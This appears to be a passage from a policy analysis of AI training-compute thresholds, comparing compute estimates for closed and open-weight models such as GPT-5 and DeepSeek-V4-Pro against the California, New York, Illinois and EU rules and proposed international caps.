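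This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. During reinforcement learning the model has to attempt the practice tasks, so every experiment takes more compute on a larger model. Suitable tasks also take time to design and collect. Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

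Transformer adds that the supply of chips was also a limit. It gives You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, You thought committing so many to a single run would have been irresponsible.

Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its account. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, although Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could instead have trained a small model to imitate a large one. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, partly from press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $9 billion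 in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so a rule that counted experiments might reverse the ranking of the two models.

Epoch AI's own tables also conflict with the claim that GPT-4.5 took more compute to train than GPT-5, since they list 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The claim depends on the evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware and cost, and on setting aside the estimate from its test scores. That approach seems right, but the saving in compute is then inferred from two uncertain totals, neither of which OpenAI has published.

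Developers could improve agents through post-training and stay below 10^26 FLOP only while post-training used little compute, as it did in early 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that began with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 1% as much post-training would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training after four months. After eight months, post-training would equal pre-training and bring the total to 10^26 FLOP, and after twelve months post-training alone would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in total training compute to resume, and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

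### Developers' own danger levels

Anthropic and OpenAI each test new models for dangerous abilities and apply stricter safeguards when a model reaches a set level. These levels offer a rough check on whether the 10^26 FLOP line separated the models that worried their developers from the rest.

Under Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), a model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the lower standard, ASL-2, after testing six versions from different points in training. It based the decision on the highest score any version achieved. In human trials, some participants did better on stand-in weapons tasks with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the model was still well short of the ASL-3 threshold, but saw "a substantial probability"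 that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. This is the best evidence in favour of the compute line, since the larger model raised the concern. But the estimated compute range for Opus 4 extends well below 10^26 FLOP, so a reporting rule set at 10^26 might not have covered it. In September, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever that model's compute was, Anthropic had extended the higher level from its largest class of Claude models to the middle one in four months.

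In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. The product browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user. OpenAI called the classification a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training compute, and there is no public estimate.

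Three weeks later OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is right, a model below the 2023 threshold had reached a level that OpenAI considered dangerous enough for extra safeguards. This is an important counterexample to the drafters' hope that new dangers would first appear above the threshold, but it depends on a speculative estimate and a precautionary rating.

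The ratings also concern weapons knowledge, which is a different ability from repairing software or operating a desktop. They come from each company's own tests and do not cover xAI's models, so the comparison omits the two largest known training runs of the year.

### Closed models of 2026

The closed frontier models of 2026 have no public compute estimates. Epoch AI's capability table includes models released up to June of that year, but its compute column is empty for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 Beta. The table labels Claude Fable 5 "Confident", but the label must refer to some other recorded value, since the model has no compute figure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the latest leading closed model from an American developer with an estimate in the table.

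## Open-weight agents trained with less than 10^25 FLOP

The best-documented agents of 2025 are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers usually publish the model's size and the amount of training data, so outsiders can calculate training compute instead of inferring it from test scores. The models below probably all used less than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the 2023 reporting threshold, though the last one is close to that limit. The compute estimates and the capability index come from Epoch AI. On that index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

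| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Sept 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 141.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.1 |
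| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Dec 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |

Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, as is Alibaba, which released the coding model Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Qwen3-235B, a related general-purpose model, at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the nearest firm figure for Qwen3-Coder, but it is only a rough guide because Qwen3-Coder is a separate, larger model.

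### From published inputs to a total

DeepSeek gives both inputs for the parameters-and-data formula in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reports the hardware, which allows a check that most models do not. The full training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower links between chips. At the 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second, running without a pause, those chips could have done

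2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure is a physical ceiling that requires no guess about utilisation, and it is a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the reported chip-hours are right, DeepSeek-V3 cannot have crossed that threshold. The true total must be far lower, because no real run reaches full speed. The formula's estimate corresponds to about 17% of the chips' peak 8-bit rate during pre-training, or 35% of the 16-bit rate. An estimate based only on chip-hours and an assumed 40% utilisation at the 8-bit rate would have been 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the formula's estimate.

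Pre-training took 2.664 million of the GPU hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek's widely repeated cost of $5.576 million is the total hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges. If developing the model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, the range that Cottier and colleagues found for other models, the full project used between 4.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

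The same formula reproduces other entries in the table. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu trained that model on 23 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which gives 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI uses the same figure for GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, without counting their additional training. Both models probably still fall below 10^25 FLOP, because the additional training would have to use more compute than the entire original run to bring either one to that level.

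gpt-oss-120b is harder to pin down. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company gives 5.1 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100-hours, but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". To reach Epoch AI's 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP through pre-training alone, the model would have had to read about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Either much of the compute went into post-training or the chips ran well below the speed that Epoch AI's estimate requires. In the second case the estimate is too high, which leaves the model even further below the line.

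### Why so little compute was enough

A developer can enlarge a mixture-of-experts model without increasing the compute per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the base model of K2 Thinking, measures how much training compute this saves. Moonshot kept the number of active parameters fixed and increased the number of experts the model chooses from. Activating one expert in 48 reached the same prediction error with 1.69 times less compute than activating one in 8, and 1.15 times less than activating one in 32, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Kimi K2 uses the one-in-48 design and has 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 12% fewer active ones. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

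Older designs needed far more compute. Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its November 2024 version scores 128.7 on Epoch AI's index, four points below DeepSeek-V3, which came out a month later and used about a sixth of the compute. Zhipu also used less compute as it improved its methods. Epoch AI estimates that its earlier GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as much as GLM-4.5.

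Post-training accounts for much of the rest. DeepSeek's models gained almost 14 index points between V3 and V3.2, while Epoch AI's figure for their training compute rose by only 27%. Part of the gain comes from reasoning at length before answering, and the compute used for that does not count as training compute.

### Coding scores and who ran the tests

On SWE-bench Verified, Moonshot reports 65.8% for Kimi K2, Zhipu reports 64.2% for GLM-4.5, and OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. All three beat the 49.0% that Anthropic reported for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, with roughly a seventh to a twelfth of its estimated compute. OpenAI also reports 60.7% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which it trained with almost ten times fewer chip-hours than gpt-oss-120b. These developers all promoted their models for agent work, so the models qualify as working agents. DeepSeek-V3 and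 R1 are weaker examples because DeepSeek released them as general models.

Independent figures are scarcer and lower than those developers report. In September 2025, Epoch AI measured 52% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an update of V3, with a standard error of about 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% in the same scaffold.

Developers and outside evaluators can report very different scores for the same model. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training coding agents, lists Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 4 as 72.7%, while Epoch AI measured about 61%. If open models also scored 12 points lower in Epoch AI's setup, Kimi K2 would score about 54%, close to DeepSeek-V3.1. This is only a guess, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

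Several ordinary testing choices produce gaps of this size. A developer can adapt the scaffold to its own model, while an independent tester uses the same scaffold for every model. Reasoning effort also affects scores, and gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% on its lowest setting and 62.4% on its highest. The number of attempts matters too. Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model, solved 48.6% of the problems on a single try, but at least one of ten tries succeeded on 74.0% of them. Epoch AI's scores rose when it overhauled its scaffold in 2026, so the 52% that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored on the older scaffold may be too low.

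The table in *Kimi-Dev* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49.0% under the heading "SWE-Agent", the same figure that Anthropic had published from its own tests. The table probably combines scores that different companies obtained in different ways, so comparisons between open and closed models are more reliable when one tester runs them all in the same setup.

To test whether attackers could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous after release, OpenAI also fine-tuned it for biology and hacking. Its safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b, received that rating in biology.

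### The 2026 models and the gap to closed ones

According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot built the model by continuing to pre-train Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, this time mixing images and video with text. The two rounds of pre-training, each on roughly 15 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, come to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Moonshot also trained the model to split a job among several copies of itself that work in parallel, which made wide searches up to 4.5 times faster. *Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

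DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's report, gives 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below 10^25 FLOP. The formula omits all post-training and some of the computation in attention, and the omitted attention computation came to 9% for Llama 3.1 405B. It may be smaller for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek redesigned attention to use less computation. Still, the margin is so small that V4-Pro is better described as at 10^25 than below it. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

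How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the benchmark. According to devtake's *DeepSeek V4 lands*, DeepSeek measured V4-Pro at 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, within 0.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only eleven weeks earlier. But at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are defective, and a model that solved only the sound problems would score about 84% if it solved all of them. Strong models score close to that level even when their abilities differ, and OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark two months before V4-Pro came out.

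Epoch AI's general index shows a wider gap. The next table lists each open-weight model with the first closed model in the index to score at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Index | Closed model that got there first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 | o1 (Dec 2024), 142.7 | About 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 146.1 | o3 (Apr 2025), 147.1 | About 7 months |
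| Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 148.4 | GPT-5 (Aug 2025), 150.0 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | 149.7 | GPT-5 (Aug 2025), 150.0 | About 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025), 153.4 | About 7 months |

The lag has been roughly six to nine months since late 2025, but the individual scores are uncertain. V4-Pro's interval runs from 146.9 to 156.9, so it could be level with either o3 or GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4-Pro, scores higher, at 151.4. Epoch AI has no compute figures for K2.6 or GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight models in its table, so they are as hard to classify by compute as the closed models.

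These models caught up with closed models later, but with much less training compute. V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of its estimated compute, and Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4 six months after Grok 4's release with less than a fiftieth. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4-Pro and scores nine points higher, so the leading closed-model companies were still well ahead.

### Did larger models do part of the work?

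Distillation is training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. The student acquires some of what its teacher learned, using much less compute than the teacher's training took. If open-weight models gained their abilities this way, figures such as 4 × 10^24 FLOP understate the compute behind those abilities.

DeepSeek discloses that it trained V3 on reasoning from its own R1 series. R1 and V3 share a pre-trained base, so counting the training compute of both adds little, and Epoch AI's total for R1 is only 6% above its total for V3. The Decoder reports that in-house distillation also plays a central role in the post-training of V4.

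Moonshot used synthetic data at an earlier stage. For Kimi K2, it had a language model rewrite knowledge-rich documents in different styles and checked the rewrites against the originals. Moonshot describes the rewriter only as "a large language model", which could be its own or another company's. In a test on an early version of K2, ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on short factual questions, while a single pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. In practice, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice. It also generated a large set of tool-use demonstrations, partly in simulated environments.

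The allegation that DeepSeek distils directly from GPT or Claude is more serious. The Decoder calls it a "frequently raised suspicion" and adds that DeepSeek's V4 report, "unsurprisingly", does not confirm it. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence either way, because a company that had done this would have little reason to publish it. Anyone can pay for a closed model's answers and train on them. The best evidence would be in the usage records of OpenAI and Anthropic.

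How much compute distillation adds to a model's total depends on what one counts. The narrow approach adds only the compute used to produce the synthetic text, which the EU's recital on training compute appears to include. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. If a model of Kimi K2's size had written all 15.5 trillion tokens of K2's training text from source passages of equal length, the reading and writing would have taken 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and raised K2's total from 3.0 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^24. A closed teacher with ten times as many active parameters would use ten times as much compute per token, but it would probably write far less than a whole pre-training corpus. With that teacher, writing one trillion tokens, again from source passages of equal length, would add 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

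The broad approach also counts the teacher's training compute, which then makes up most of the total. The pairings below are arbitrary, and no public evidence confirms any of them.

| Open-weight model | Own compute (FLOP) | Hypothetical teacher | Teacher's compute (FLOP) | Sum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
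| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Counting a teacher's training compute would put these models above 10^25 FLOP if the teacher was any leading closed model, but above 10^26 only if the teacher itself exceeded 10^26. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, no company had released a model with an estimated compute above 10^26. The largest estimate for a language model then available was 5.0 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and V3 would total about 5.3 × 10^25 even with that model as its teacher. The only available model that might have exceeded 10^26 was o1, which has no estimate. From February 2025 onwards, Grok 3 and probably GPT-4.5 were available as teachers, so later open models could exceed 10^26 if their teachers' compute is counted.

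Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's is a harsh way to count, since the same teacher may serve millions of customers and several students. But it does address the fair question of whether the student could have existed without the teacher. The lag between open and closed models doesn't settle this, because a company that works out a rival's methods for itself also arrives months late, just as a student must wait for its teacher. R1 is the best evidence for independent work, because it came out about a month after the full version of o1. However, o1-preview had been available since September, so DeepSeek had four months to learn from it.

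## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 count, and whom they cover

Whether a teacher model's compute should count towards its student's total is also a legal question, and New York's legislature at first decided that it should. California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on the largest AI models between September 2025 and July 2026. The European Commission had published guidelines to the EU's rules in July 2025. By then several developers were selling capable agents that had probably taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but all three states kept 10^26 as their threshold. They specified what compute counts towards the total and added a test of the company's revenue.

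### California's second attempt

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier model.

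The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. The penalty clause sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and covers only large frontier developers.

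SB 1047 used a $100 million training cost to decide which models it covered. SB 53 uses revenue only to decide how much a company must do. A well-funded start-up with $100 million in revenue could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and have to publish little more than a fact sheet.

The legislature clearly had agents in mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the duties to assess and report such risks apply only to frontier models, and many of the agents that could work without much supervision in 2025 were probably below the compute threshold.

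The California Legislature chose this deliberately, writing in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The findings repeat Newsom's 2024 warning about small models, but as a reason to legislate later.

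From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can predict their compute because they budget for it, but outsiders cannot count the operations used to train a closed model. The department can only recommend a change, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold itself.

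### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act had a wider definition when the legislature first passed it. According to the National Law Review, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

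The distillation clause would have covered fewer models than this suggests. The teacher had to be a frontier model, so the clause would not have covered models distilled from Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The act also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled model that cost $6 million to train would have been exempt, however strong the teacher. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that large developers distil from their own big ones.

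Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment to the New York act removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's compute figure, counting rule and $500 million revenue test.

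The amended act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not explicitly let it change the 10^26 figure.

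Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, California's counting rule and the $500 million test. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it to check whether it has met its safety duties.

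Regulators rely on the developer's own count of training compute, and an audit could correct errors in it. But the act does not require audit reports to include the training compute of the company's models. Only companies already above the threshold have to hire an auditor, so no auditor would examine a company that wrongly put all of its models below 10^26 FLOP.

None of the three states' laws clearly addresses a model that one company trains and another improves. Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used that much. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so probably neither company qualifies. The Illinois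 General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), from May, would have counted people who modify somebody else's frontier model as frontier developers if they met the definition for the modified version. The definitions in the final act omit this provision.

### The European count

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) keep the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images from text.

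The EU also counts more kinds of computation. Developers must include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onwards, unless another company modifies it significantly. A developer that gives a model more reinforcement learning and sells it under a new name would therefore have trouble restarting the count.

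A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer expects it to. The notice must include the estimated compute and how the developer estimated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission should receive compute estimates that outsiders have had to infer from test scores and satellite images.

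The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new act of parliament.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Cost or revenue test | What the text lists in the count |
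|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 10^26, or distilled from a frontier model | Model cost above $100 million ($5 million if distilled); company total above $100 million | Distilled models covered separately |
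| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act with 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | None | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation |

### The same training run under different rules

The counting rule can decide whether a law covers a model. Suppose a developer pre-trains Model A with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses as much again for reinforcement learning. Under the pre-training-only rule that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the total is 6 × 10^25 and the model is below the American line. Under the state laws it is

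6 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

and the developer has to report.

Synthetic data can make the same difference. Suppose Model B also uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, but only half as much reinforcement learning, and another model uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text for it. That is a quarter of the pre-training compute, about the same share as for Microsoft's phi-4, which is an extreme case.

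| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

Model B passes 10^26 FLOP only if the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts. The state laws do not list synthetic data generation, but under their wording the total "shall include" the listed stages, so a regulator could argue that it includes others. The EU's list does mention synthetic data, but this makes no difference for Model B, which passes 10^25 on pre-training alone.

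DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is only 3% below the threshold for the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The wider European count includes post-training and synthetic data, which could easily add enough compute to cross that threshold.

### Three problems with counting compute

In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described three ways in which compute rules were becoming less closely tied to what models can do.

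An operation in one stage of training can add much more ability than an operation in another. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, on its high setting, scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the scores were 50% and 95%. One estimate is that the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain came from o1's longer answers, and the comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

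DeepSeek's R1-Zero model rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning. By one estimate, that stage used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, which is more than the 6% Epoch AI estimated for the related R1 but still small.

No law solves this problem, because all of them count every operation equally. A regulator could give reasoning training a heavier weight, but choosing the weight would require knowing how much ability each stage adds, which the article describes as poorly understood. Including post-training in the total is a cruder fix, but it helps, because reasoning compute was growing so fast that a rule that ignored it would soon miss much of the total.

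Developers also use compute outside pre-training and post-training. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's internal predictions as well as its finished answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. According to Epoch AI, most policies count only the compute used to train the student.

Reward models are separate models that judge answers during reinforcement learning, and their quality limits how much the main model can learn. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. According to the article, the rules of the time did not count any of this compute.

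The laws differ most on this second problem. The EU counts synthetic data. New York included distilled models and then dropped them, and the final state laws mention neither distillation nor reward models. Counting everything would also be difficult, because the developer of a student model may not know how much compute went into training the teacher.

The last problem is that better software around a model can improve its work without adding to its training compute, as SWE-agent showed in 2024. The example given is Claude Code.

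The state laws address combining a model with other software only if the model itself is above the compute threshold. They define releasing a model to include giving it to others to combine with other software, and they treat harm from such a combination as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. The company that builds the scaffold has no duties of its own under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that businesses that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act. The EU's approach is better, at least on paper, because the Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold based on what the model can do.

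### Regulating the company

To reduce the dependence on compute, the writers suggest better measures, more testing, rules for particular uses, and company-level regulation. A company-level rule selects developers by criteria such as revenue or research spending, and applies to their models whatever their training compute. It would cover GPT-5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI is a large company. Nobody would have to settle whether GPT-5 was above or below 10^26, or which stages of its training count.

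The $500 million revenue test mostly narrows the laws' coverage. A company must first have a model above 10^26 FLOP, and the test then limits which of those companies owe the fuller duties. OpenAI probably qualifies as a large frontier developer through GPT-4.5, if the hardware evidence about that model is right. But the required safety framework, published risk assessments and incident reports concern frontier models, so the state laws would not require any of them for GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is correct. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

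California has one company-level rule. Its whistleblower protections apply to employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, and this part of the law uses the term "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". Once a company qualifies through one large model, the protections therefore extend to reports about its other models. An OpenAI employee who believed that GPT-5 posed a specific and substantial danger to the public could be protected when reporting it, even though OpenAI itself would not have to report anything about the model.

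A full company-level rule would impose paperwork on a rich company's harmless models. A revenue test based on the previous year would also miss small developers and new companies with a great deal of investment but few customers. Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one twenty-fourth of the states' 10^26 threshold, so a state could cover its developer, Moonshot, only through a revenue test, and only if Moonshot's revenue were high enough.

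Neither compute nor revenue thresholds would cover someone with little revenue who downloads an open-weight agent, fine-tunes it with almost no compute and puts it in a better scaffold. The original developer may also fall below both thresholds.

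## Which agents each proposed cap would have stopped

None of these laws forbids a training run, but several proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

### The four proposals

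The lowest cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval.

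The treaty targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and they cite the growing length of software tasks that models complete as evidence that models are getting better at pursuing goals. Preventing much better coding agents is therefore a step towards their aim, although coding agents are not a target in themselves.

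The proposal sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP because models of that size are expected to be safe with current methods, and because this leaves a margin for better methods. It describes the cap as slightly below the compute of models "near the state of the art" in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. That is true of open-weight models, but GPT-5, released that month, probably used about 66 times the compute the cap allows.

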